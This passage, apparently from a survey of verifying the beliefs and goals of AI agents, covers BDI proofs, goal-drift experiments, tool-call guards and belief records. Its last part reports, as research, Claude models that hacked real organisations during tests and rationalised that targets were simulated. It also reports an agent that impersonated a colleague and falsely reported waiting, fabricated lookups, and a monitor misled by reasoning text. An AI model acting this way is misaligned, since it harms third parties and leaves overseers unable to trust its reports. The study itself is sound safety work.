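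**The proof shows only that the agent follows the designers' ranking, given what the agent believes about the available plans.** It does not verify the ranking itself. If the designers had ranked infrastructure above people, AJPF could have proved just as easily that the agent obeyed that ranking, and the aircraft would have landed among the people. The proof also relies on the planner's labels. Because the policy ignores the degree of a violation, a tiny risk to one person outweighs near-certain damage to a power line.

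*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) therefore recommends a second kind of check, which tests the agent's values against scenarios where people agree on the right answer. It describes a smart home that had to respond to a fire at night. The home's values looked sensible: keeping people safe had a value of 10, and having the lights on had a value of -1 because it used electricity. The home also followed a version of the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. People could not leave in the dark, so evacuating them required having the lights on. Because that counted as a bad consequence, the home was not allowed to evacuate anyone.

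Someone who approved each value separately could easily have missed this. Checking the requirement that the house always evacuate in a fire reveals it. The developers at first disagreed about how to fix the model, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting the electricity used as a separate consequence of the lights being on.

If the ranking changes, the verifiers have to repeat both kinds of check. The aircraft requirements list concerns in order of rank, so they would have to rewrite the requirements as well as the program. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent learning its users' values could store them as explicit rules and test itself against standard scenarios after each change. *Formal Raising* (2026) similarly proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, with priorities that people can reconfigure.

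### Retraining a component

Retraining a camera's neural network changes which percepts the agent receives, but not what it does with them. A proof that covered every combination of percepts therefore still holds, but one that assumed something about the network, such as a limit on its errors, applies only if the new network meets the same assumption. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers would need to test the new network against the assumption and estimate again how often the network violates it. They would not need to derive the assumption again, because it came from the controller and the aircraft's movement.

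None of this helps if the retrained component makes the decisions. A language-model agent receives its goal as text and usually produces its plans as it works, so an earlier proof has no fixed set of plans to cover. Researchers instead run such agents on long tasks and measure whether they keep to the goal.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it with a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent, in its system prompt (the standing instructions given at the start), either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The simulation made these goals conflict. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

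The main drift score measures how much pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each setting. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores were 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

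In a harder test, the agent had a temporary goal of making money and had to switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. This resembles a BDI agent dropping a subgoal it has achieved. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs with a temporary goal, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Across the models, failing to sell was a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

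To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long, meaningless message. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the history was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

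Newer models drifted much less on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it for 30 steps on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift except in the older GPT-4o mini. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the takeover tests with the fund.

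Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would accept a new goal. After 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions instead of higher profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch and kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) applied the test to software development. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks under a standing instruction, while the code contained comments arguing against it. They ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. When the instruction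 favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini showed no comparable drift. Attackers who can edit the code could exploit this by inventing security concerns to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions.

Recent agents can keep to their goals for much longer when they are just doing a job. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, and scored goal retention separately from adherence to the original plan. On large tasks, gpt-6.1-sol's plan adherence fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but its goal retention stayed at 100%. Most of the work outside the plan still served the goal, often because someone had approved an addition after the agent wrote its plan. A test that counted every departure from the plan as drift would have penalised the agent for adapting correctly.

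### What a drift test measures

These experiments measure what an agent does under particular conditions. Arike and colleagues chose trades as their measure partly because a model's account of its own goals may be unreliable, and they make no claims about its internal states. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) criticises evaluations that trust an agent's own report that it has finished. It also argues that a single drift score can hide two faults. The goal may be missing from the agent's later context, or the goal may be present but the agent loses track of which object it refers to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) identifies context compaction, in which software compresses an agent's history to save space, as one possible cause of drift. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still have no standard criterion for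 goal drift.

A low drift score also does not show that an agent has good values. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, agents managed an emergency room queue and had to put insured patients first. Messages and deaths in the simulation put pressure on them to treat the sickest first instead. Agents that did so scored worse, although many people would prefer their choices. As with the aircraft's ethical policy, the test does not check whether the assigned goal is a good one.

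Even for the assigned goal, a test is weaker than a proof because it covers only some of the possible runs. If *n* independent runs show no drift, the true rate of drift could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is about 26% for ten runs and 1.2% for 240. These limits apply only to new runs under the same conditions, and a change in conditions can matter a lot. In the takeover experiments, models that had shown almost no drift went wrong when they inherited a different history. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, and Menon and colleagues saw signs of this in some transcripts.

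Behavioural tests also cannot establish why an agent kept to its goal. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its earlier choices. An agent that has bought profitable stocks for 30 steps may still be pursuing profit, or it may be repeating its earlier trades, and its behaviour would look the same until the goal changed. In a BDI agent, a verifier could look up the goal instead of inferring it from behaviour.

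## What can be verified when the agent is built on a language model?

A verifier can look up a BDI agent's beliefs and goals in stored lists, but a language-model agent has no such lists. At each step the model receives a text containing its instructions, its past tool calls and their results, and it produces the next call or message as more text. A line in that text such as "the order has shipped" may or may not affect what the agent does next, and the verifier cannot look up whether it will.

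An agent built on a language model also has no fixed set of plans to search, and the model's output can differ between two runs with the same input. A model checker could in principle try every output, but a message of ten tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷ forms. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents, and found no system that formally guarantees safety for a whole task.

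Engineers can instead verify the program around the model, the tool calls the model makes, or a written record of what it takes to be true. This is useful only if the part they verify governs what the agent does.

### A language model inside a BDI program

One approach keeps a BDI program in charge and makes the language model one of its components, much as the inspection rover uses learned components to classify images. Suppose a shop builds a refund assistant this way. The language model reads each customer's message and reports percepts from a fixed list, such as "wants a refund" or "gives an email address". The BDI program turns these into beliefs, picks a plan and calls the tools. One requirement might be:

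□(A issue_refund ⇒ B owner_confirmed)

AJPF can check this by treating the language model as part of an unstructured environment, without looking inside it. The proof then covers every misreading that the list can express and still applies if the shop switches to a different language model.

The requirement concerns only the program's belief that it has confirmed the owner. That belief is probably reliable if it comes from a database lookup. But if it comes from the language model's reading of the conversation, a persuasive customer might get the model to report a false confirmation, and the program would then refund the wrong person without breaking the requirement.

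The language model could also supply plans, as the separate planner does for the unmanned aircraft in an emergency. The proof would then depend on the model labelling its plans correctly. It may not do so reliably, because language models have done poorly on the related task of translating English into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations had the right meaning. Given a wrong translation, a planner can produce a plan that solves the translated problem but not the original one.

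The BDI program governs the agent's actions only if the language model cannot bypass it to use the tools. But this restriction means the refund assistant can handle only the requests that its percepts and plans cover, whereas much of the appeal of language models is that they can handle requests nobody anticipated.

### Rules on tool calls

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Agent-C, a system that lets the language model choose what to do but checks every tool call before it runs. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. One shop rule requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. In one test, a second language model, DynaGuard, checked the agent's calls against the written policy. When a customer called Sofia Li asked to return a camera, the agent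 still looked up her order and disclosed its details without identifying her.

Developers write rules for Agent-C in a small specification language, and the software translates them into first-order logic. For looking up an order, the rule becomes roughly:

∀t [ call(t) = get_order_details ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( call(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) ≠ error ∧ output(t′) = owner(order) ) ]

Every time the agent looks up an order, it must already have looked up a user by email and found the order's owner. The owner's name comes from the shop's database, through read-only functions that the tool's developers provide. The full rule also requires that the order exist.

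When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It adds the proposed call to the list of calls made so far and translates that list into logic too.
2. It asks an automatic solver whether any complete run could begin with these calls and satisfy all the rules.
3. If such a run exists, the call goes ahead. If Sofia Li's order were the first thing the agent looked up, there would be no earlier time t′, so no such run could exist and Agent-C would reject the call.
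4. After a rejection, the model tries again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete the rejected call and resume from that point. With a commercial model behind a web interface, it has to send the whole prompt again.
5. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C records an error message, which the model receives at the next step.

The solver looks for one continuation that obeys the rules. If Agent-C required every continuation to obey them, it would reject nearly everything, because almost any run could still break a rule later.

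The table shows results for the 115 ordinary shop tasks. AgentSpec is an earlier system that also enforces written rules on tool calls.

| Model | Guard | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
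| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

The 100% figures are expected, since Agent-C blocks any call that breaks the rules. The last column is more informative. The agents completed more tasks with Agent-C, though a guard could easily have made them useless. This is partly because a task counts only if the agent stays within the rules. But on the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). In 17 further shop tasks, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of them without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

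A study that Dantas and colleagues describe had a much worse result, also on τ-bench. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and note that only one study has measured it. Agent-C may avoid most of it because its rules cover the whole policy, so they also block other routes that break the policy. This is only a guess, because the studies used different guards.

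Agent-C's list of past calls does govern the agent, because no tool runs without passing the check. The guarantee still has several gaps:

- It assumes that no other process changes the shop's data between the check and the call.
- It is much weaker for rules about the future. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the solver allows the opening because the closing might come later. If the model stops before then, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.
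- It does not cover the truth of what the agent tells the customer.

Some rules also depend on the model's judgment. The shop requires a customer's explicit approval before certain changes, and Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records this approval. If the model mistakenly treated a hesitant reply as approval and called this tool, the rule would be satisfied even though the customer had not agreed.

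### Evidence that agents do not use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that rules on tool calls would only partly prevent. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A rule could have blocked the renaming. But sending messages and waiting for replies are normal parts of the job, and the agent would still have been wrong about whom it had asked.

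To find out how common such errors are, Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from two public collections, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. They traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. A belief here is an assumption that appears in the agents' plans and messages, since the researchers did not examine the models' internals. Half of the errors occurred in about the first 18% of the run. The largest groups were bad decisions made with adequate information (40 runs) and fabrications (25 runs), such as reporting a lookup that never took place.

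In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the error was present before the failure appeared, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

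Agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state and only 4 removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. A BDI agent can fail in the same way if its programmer forgets a rule for deleting a belief, but a verifier can detect from the program that the rule is missing.

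These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failures and so left out runs in which an agent noticed its mistake, corrected it and succeeded. The language model Claude did the annotation, and they have not yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators on the same questions. As a partial check, they compared its results with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. Claude's answer was within one step of the human label in 59% of them, although the two answer slightly different questions.

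*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) shows a similar pattern. The benchmark has 227 tasks, each designed so that a change partway through spoils the original plan. For example, prices move while an agent is buying the cheapest plane ticket. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of the tasks. One of the dominant failures was "stale-state execution", in which the agent keeps acting on a state of the world that no longer exists. In one case, it repeatedly retried a route that had become blocked. Hui and colleagues do not report how many failures were of this kind, and newer models may well score higher.

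### Keeping an explicit record of beliefs

In 2026, several groups responded to such failures by giving agents a record that is closer to a belief base. Their systems differ in who writes the record and how tightly it controls the agent.

EvoBelief, from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, records how the environment responds to actions. Each entry has the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

which means that if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen. The system writes a new entry when a prediction fails, or when the agent needs to know something before it can decide. At first the entry is only a hypothesis and cannot guide ordinary decisions. It becomes a validated rule after enough successful tests in different episodes and with different objects, and the event that suggested it does not count. If later evidence contradicts a rule, the system narrows it, suspends it or retires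 it. This is much more cautious than the AGM postulate of Success, under which an agent accepts every new piece of information at once.

In a simulated household, for example, EvoBelief learned from tasks with bread and lettuce that cooling works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. It later had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. The language model predicted that the agent could cool the mug from across the kitchen. The learned rule corrected this prediction, so the agent went to the fridge first and finished in 10 decisions. A version without learned rules tried to cool the mug from where it stood and never recovered.

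EvoBelief can also drop a belief that has gone out of date. In a series of 40 simulated puzzles, the key that opened a door changed without warning after the 20th puzzle. When the old rule failed, the system dropped it, ran new experiments and validated a replacement. On puzzles that the developers had not used while building the system, it solved 69.6%, compared with 1.3% without learned rules.

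An agent could keep a record of rules and ignore it, so EvoBelief's developers let the agent learn and validate rules as usual but did not let it carry out plans based on them. Success fell, most of all on puzzles that needed a chain of several steps, which shows that the record was affecting the agent's actions. The record affects only some actions, because when no validated rule applies, the agent does what the language model would have done without it. In a set of simulated science tasks, rules guided comparatively few decisions.

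*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PoS, a system in which the language model chooses each action using a record instead of its full history. The record lists the relevant objects and their states, what the agent still has to find out, and what it still has to do. The model updates the record after each observation. A checking step then looks for entries that contradict the evidence or each other, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, and reports any problems to the model, which decides how to revise the record. The system also detects when the agent is making no progress and restricts its next actions to break the pattern.

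The check had a large effect on some tasks. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS completed 88.8% of a set of household tasks with the check and 73.9% without it. On medical diagnosis, the difference was less than a percentage point with each of the three models tested. In tests on diagnosing faults in software systems, PoS used about five times as many tokens as an agent that simply read its whole history.

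In PoS, the same language model acts, writes the record and checks it, so it may make the same mistake each time and its check is not a proof. A runtime monitor could independently test the record against a requirement such as □¬(B microwave_open ∧ B microwave_closed). But PoS describes states in ordinary language, so someone would first have to translate a description such as "the door is ajar" into microwave_open or microwave_closed.

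The Belief-State Engine takes the record out of the language model's hands entirely. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, use a separate program to calculate the probability of every possible state of the world. After action a and observation o, it updates its belief b to

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

T gives the probability that the action changes state s into s′, and Z gives the probability of the observation if the new state is s′. One test is the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening either. Suppose listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. If the agent hears the tiger on the left twice, the probability that it is there rises from 50% to 85% and then to 97%. If the agent hears it once on each side, in either order, the probability returns to 50%.

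The language model receives only these probabilities, so it gets the same input after "left, right" as after "right, left". A model that reads the history might respond differently to each. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the agent's choices depend on the past only through the calculated belief, provided the model can't also read the raw history. Of the three systems, this one links record and action most tightly. The belief contains everything from the past that an ideal decision-maker would need, though the model may still choose badly. The method also needs a full list of possible states and the right values for T and Z, which are available for a puzzle with two doors but not for most customer service calls.

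### When the record is wrong

Errors in a record matter more if the record governs what an agent does. Every language-model agent already has a kind of record in the history of its actions, which developers often shorten or tidy to save space. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when someone removes a mistake from the history but leaves it uncorrected in the world.

They used a benchmark in which an agent fills the slots of a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right value for each. They froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history, left the grid alone, and had another model continue. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or incorrect slots that were right at the end:

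| Edit to the history | Slots right at the end |
|---|---|
| No edit | 50% |
| A note with no useful information | 51% |
| A true note that names the mistake and gives the right value | 66% |
| The mistaken step rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The right value appeared in the history in both of the last two cases. It helped when the history accurately recorded the mistake, and did harm when the history made the work look finished. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of recording the mistake accurately, because the note also came from the user and made clear that work remained.

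A second experiment varied the world as well. An agent made a change to a database in a simulation of everyday apps. The researchers then either kept the change or undid it, and made the history report either success or failure. The table shows how often the next model completed the whole task:

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
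| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

In both rows, the models did better when the history matched the world. A false report of failure also led to repeated work. In tasks where the change added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history correctly reported success.

Mismatches also arise without any editing. In the original grid-filling runs, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of these the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's history listed as successfully entered. Agent-C is also vulnerable to such mismatches because it relies on what the tools return. If the email lookup wrongly reported a match, Agent-C would let the agent disclose the order.

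### Guarantees about actions and about beliefs

Some of these methods guarantee things about what the agent does, and others concern what it takes to be true:

| Method | What it establishes about actions | What it establishes about beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| BDI program around the model | The program's actions meet the requirements, given its beliefs | Nothing about whether the model's reports are true |
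| Agent-C | No tool call breaks an "always" rule | Nothing |
| EvoBelief | Nothing when no rule applies | Each rule in use has passed a set number of tests |
| PoS | Nothing | The model has looked for contradictions, and may have missed some |
| Belief-State Engine | Choices depend on the past only through the belief | The probabilities are right if the model of the environment is right |

The firmest guarantees for an ordinary language-model agent concern its actions. Like the results about BDI agents, these guarantees don't depend on how well the model reasons, but they don't cover the agent's reasons for acting. For example, Agent-C can ensure that an agent never opens a customer's order before a successful email lookup, but it can't show that the agent did the lookup to protect the customer or that later decisions take the result into account. In the table, only the Belief-State Engine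 has a formal guarantee about beliefs, which it calculates outside the language model. The record-keeping systems that rely more on the model offer test results instead.

The evidence in the wider literature is also uneven. In their review, Dantas and colleagues conclude that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. They consider translating requirements into logic the main bottleneck. In a test by Kamath and colleagues with one small model, however, rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the shop's English policy worked as well as handwritten ones. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main empirical claims their lowest rating for trustworthiness, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings. Their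 systematic search ended in May 2026, so it does not cover the belief records and failure studies published that autumn.

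## How can one tell what a language-model agent believes about its surroundings?

When a language-model agent keeps no explicit record of its beliefs, other people have to infer them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced this problem in the summer of 2026, after several of its models attacked real computer systems during tests. It published an explanation of what the models had believed in July and revised it in September.

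### Two explanations of the same attacks

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure hacking ability. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from another machine. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in a partner's test environment gave them access. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's released products. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

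Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that the real systems they found were parts of the exercise. They believed this because they had read that there was no internet access. Anthropic considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). If this account is right, most of the models' choices would come close to meeting Fisher, Dennis and Webster's standard for a rational agent, which forbids only choices the agent believes will turn out badly.

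A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentioned motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, but left open how much the models had worked out. The full analysis followed on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and attributed the models' behaviour to two faults:

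- **Biased reasoning:** the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing.
- **Recklessness:** the model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic also admitted it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It still thinks the models were only pursuing their assigned tasks, and that a sealed test environment would have prevented the attacks.

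If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should stop them, but if the drive to finish the task shaped the belief, better evidence might only lead the model to a new excuse. Anthropic tested these two explanations with four kinds of evidence, mostly on the three models from the July report.

### Reading the reasoning text

The July explanation was based on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes between actions. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model treated 72% of the tool outputs as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27% were simulated. It clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%.

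In one of these, the model wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided it was probably in a simulation. According to the July report, it took the 2026 dates on the systems as proof that someone had staged them.

The researchers then showed each tool output alone to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. The gap between 79% and 1% suggests bias, but probably overstates how much. The copies had to answer the question, whereas the original model mentioned the matter only when it came up. The copies also had not read the prompt, and an operator's statement that there is no internet is a legitimate reason to doubt that the system is real.

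That reason should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each observation doubles the odds in favour of "real", so after seven they have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, and the model should think the real internet is more likely. In practice the odds would shift more slowly, since a good replica would produce many of these signs together. But Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically in a run of almost 1,900 actions.

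Mythos 5's training may also have contributed to this bias. Many training environments are simulations, so Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the website or program was not real. Anthropic found no single root cause, but a version trained with more exercises that reward respect for boundaries scored better on a test of biased reasoning, averaging about 2.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better).

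Models do not write down everything that influences them, so their reasoning text is incomplete evidence. It can also persuade whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. With the reasoning text removed, the monitor flagged about half. However, the monitor would probably have missed an attack by another model in the July report if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

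### Asking follow-up questions

Researchers question a model about a past run by cutting the transcript at some point, inserting a question as if a person had interrupted, and sampling an answer. They can repeat this many times and at many points.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 this share had fallen to about 15%, even though the model had been gathering more evidence that the internet was real. The share dropped almost to zero after the first compaction of the model's history and jumped to about 40% after the second. The model's stated beliefs therefore seem to have depended partly on what the compacted history preserved.

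The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. The model was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% compared with 17%).

Some answers changed as soon as the researchers challenged them. At action 81, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence. When the model admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%.

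Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes the model had a settled belief to report. It may instead work out a new answer each time, influenced by the wording, in which case the contradiction shows instability and not necessarily dishonesty. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer than a direct question about the internet did.

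### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests whether a belief affects what the model does, without relying on its answers to questions. Researchers return to a chosen point in the transcript, edit the evidence there, and let the model continue many times. If the model was willing to attack because it believed everything was simulated, adding signs of the real internet should make it attack in fewer of the continuations.

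Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment about as often when it was more likely to write that its target might be real. The researchers chose one point before the model had done any harm and another just before it committed to publishing the package. At the second point, adding signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. In one run, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, "proceeding regardless".

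In the next, much blunter edit, the researchers told the model, in a line added to a tool's output, that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Another experiment added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recently the model had read it:

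| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A fixed belief about the limits of the task would not fade over three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it was already following it.

These results count heavily against the July explanation for Mythos 5, since the model's remarks about reality changed but its actions did not. They do not show that it was secretly certain the internet was real, because a model that thought there was an even chance of harming strangers, and went ahead, would produce the same results. Such a model would be reckless. The edited transcripts also contain the model's own earlier steps, so some of the bad behaviour may carry over from them. In longer replays, another Claude model invented the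 tool outputs, which may not have been realistic.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which produces a written description of an activation, and the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word.

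When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the T-lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences, although the model had not written any such words. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested "this is real" for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the reasoning text explicitly referred to a simulation. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which the autoencoder gives the same description when a system really is simulated.

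The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for instance as "building a justification for continuing". This description might only summarise the text, since the model was arguing that its environment was simulated. Such autoencoders can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic treats the internal evidence as weak and puts most trust in reasoning text and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. These are reasons to use the internal evidence carefully, but reasoning text and follow-up answers are the two kinds of evidence that depend on the model reporting accurately on itself.

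Internal readouts can also find a belief without showing how much it affects the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a score for how far a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 on 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Such an estimate would require comparing what the model does with and without the awareness.

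### Two models with different faults

The second model in the study was an unreleased research model with abilities similar to Mythos 5's. When its assigned target shut down, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet, and later broke into an unrelated organisation's system. In its reasoning, it interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as showing that the internet was real, while a separate copy of the model interpreted 66% that way. In replays of the period, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

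This model did stop when it recognised the name of a real company, which Anthropic presented in July as grounds for cautious optimism. Resampling made this much less reassuring, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would take about 130 actions before the model was more likely than not to have stopped. If they were not independent, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

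The research model's actions depended on what its reasoning text stated. When the researchers wrote the opening of that text themselves, the model backed off in 100% of runs if the opening stated that the situation was real, 14% if it was neutral and 0% if it stated that the internet was simulated. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always took it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A model that is trying to finish a task and has no permitted way to quit has an incentive to conclude that the nearest target is simulated.

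The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company. The company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's, and the model relied on the assumption that anything it could reach from the exercise was part of the exercise. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

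Resampling showed which of its beliefs mattered:

| Added to the transcript | Runs with any action against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, nearly all the remaining actions only read data. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because Opus 4.7 already accepted that it was. A verifier who asked every model only "Do you think this is real?" would have missed Opus 4.7's mistake.

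### Checks by other investigators

Anthropic was investigating its own products, so outside evidence is valuable. It signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gave METR access to further transcripts and to Anthropic's employees.

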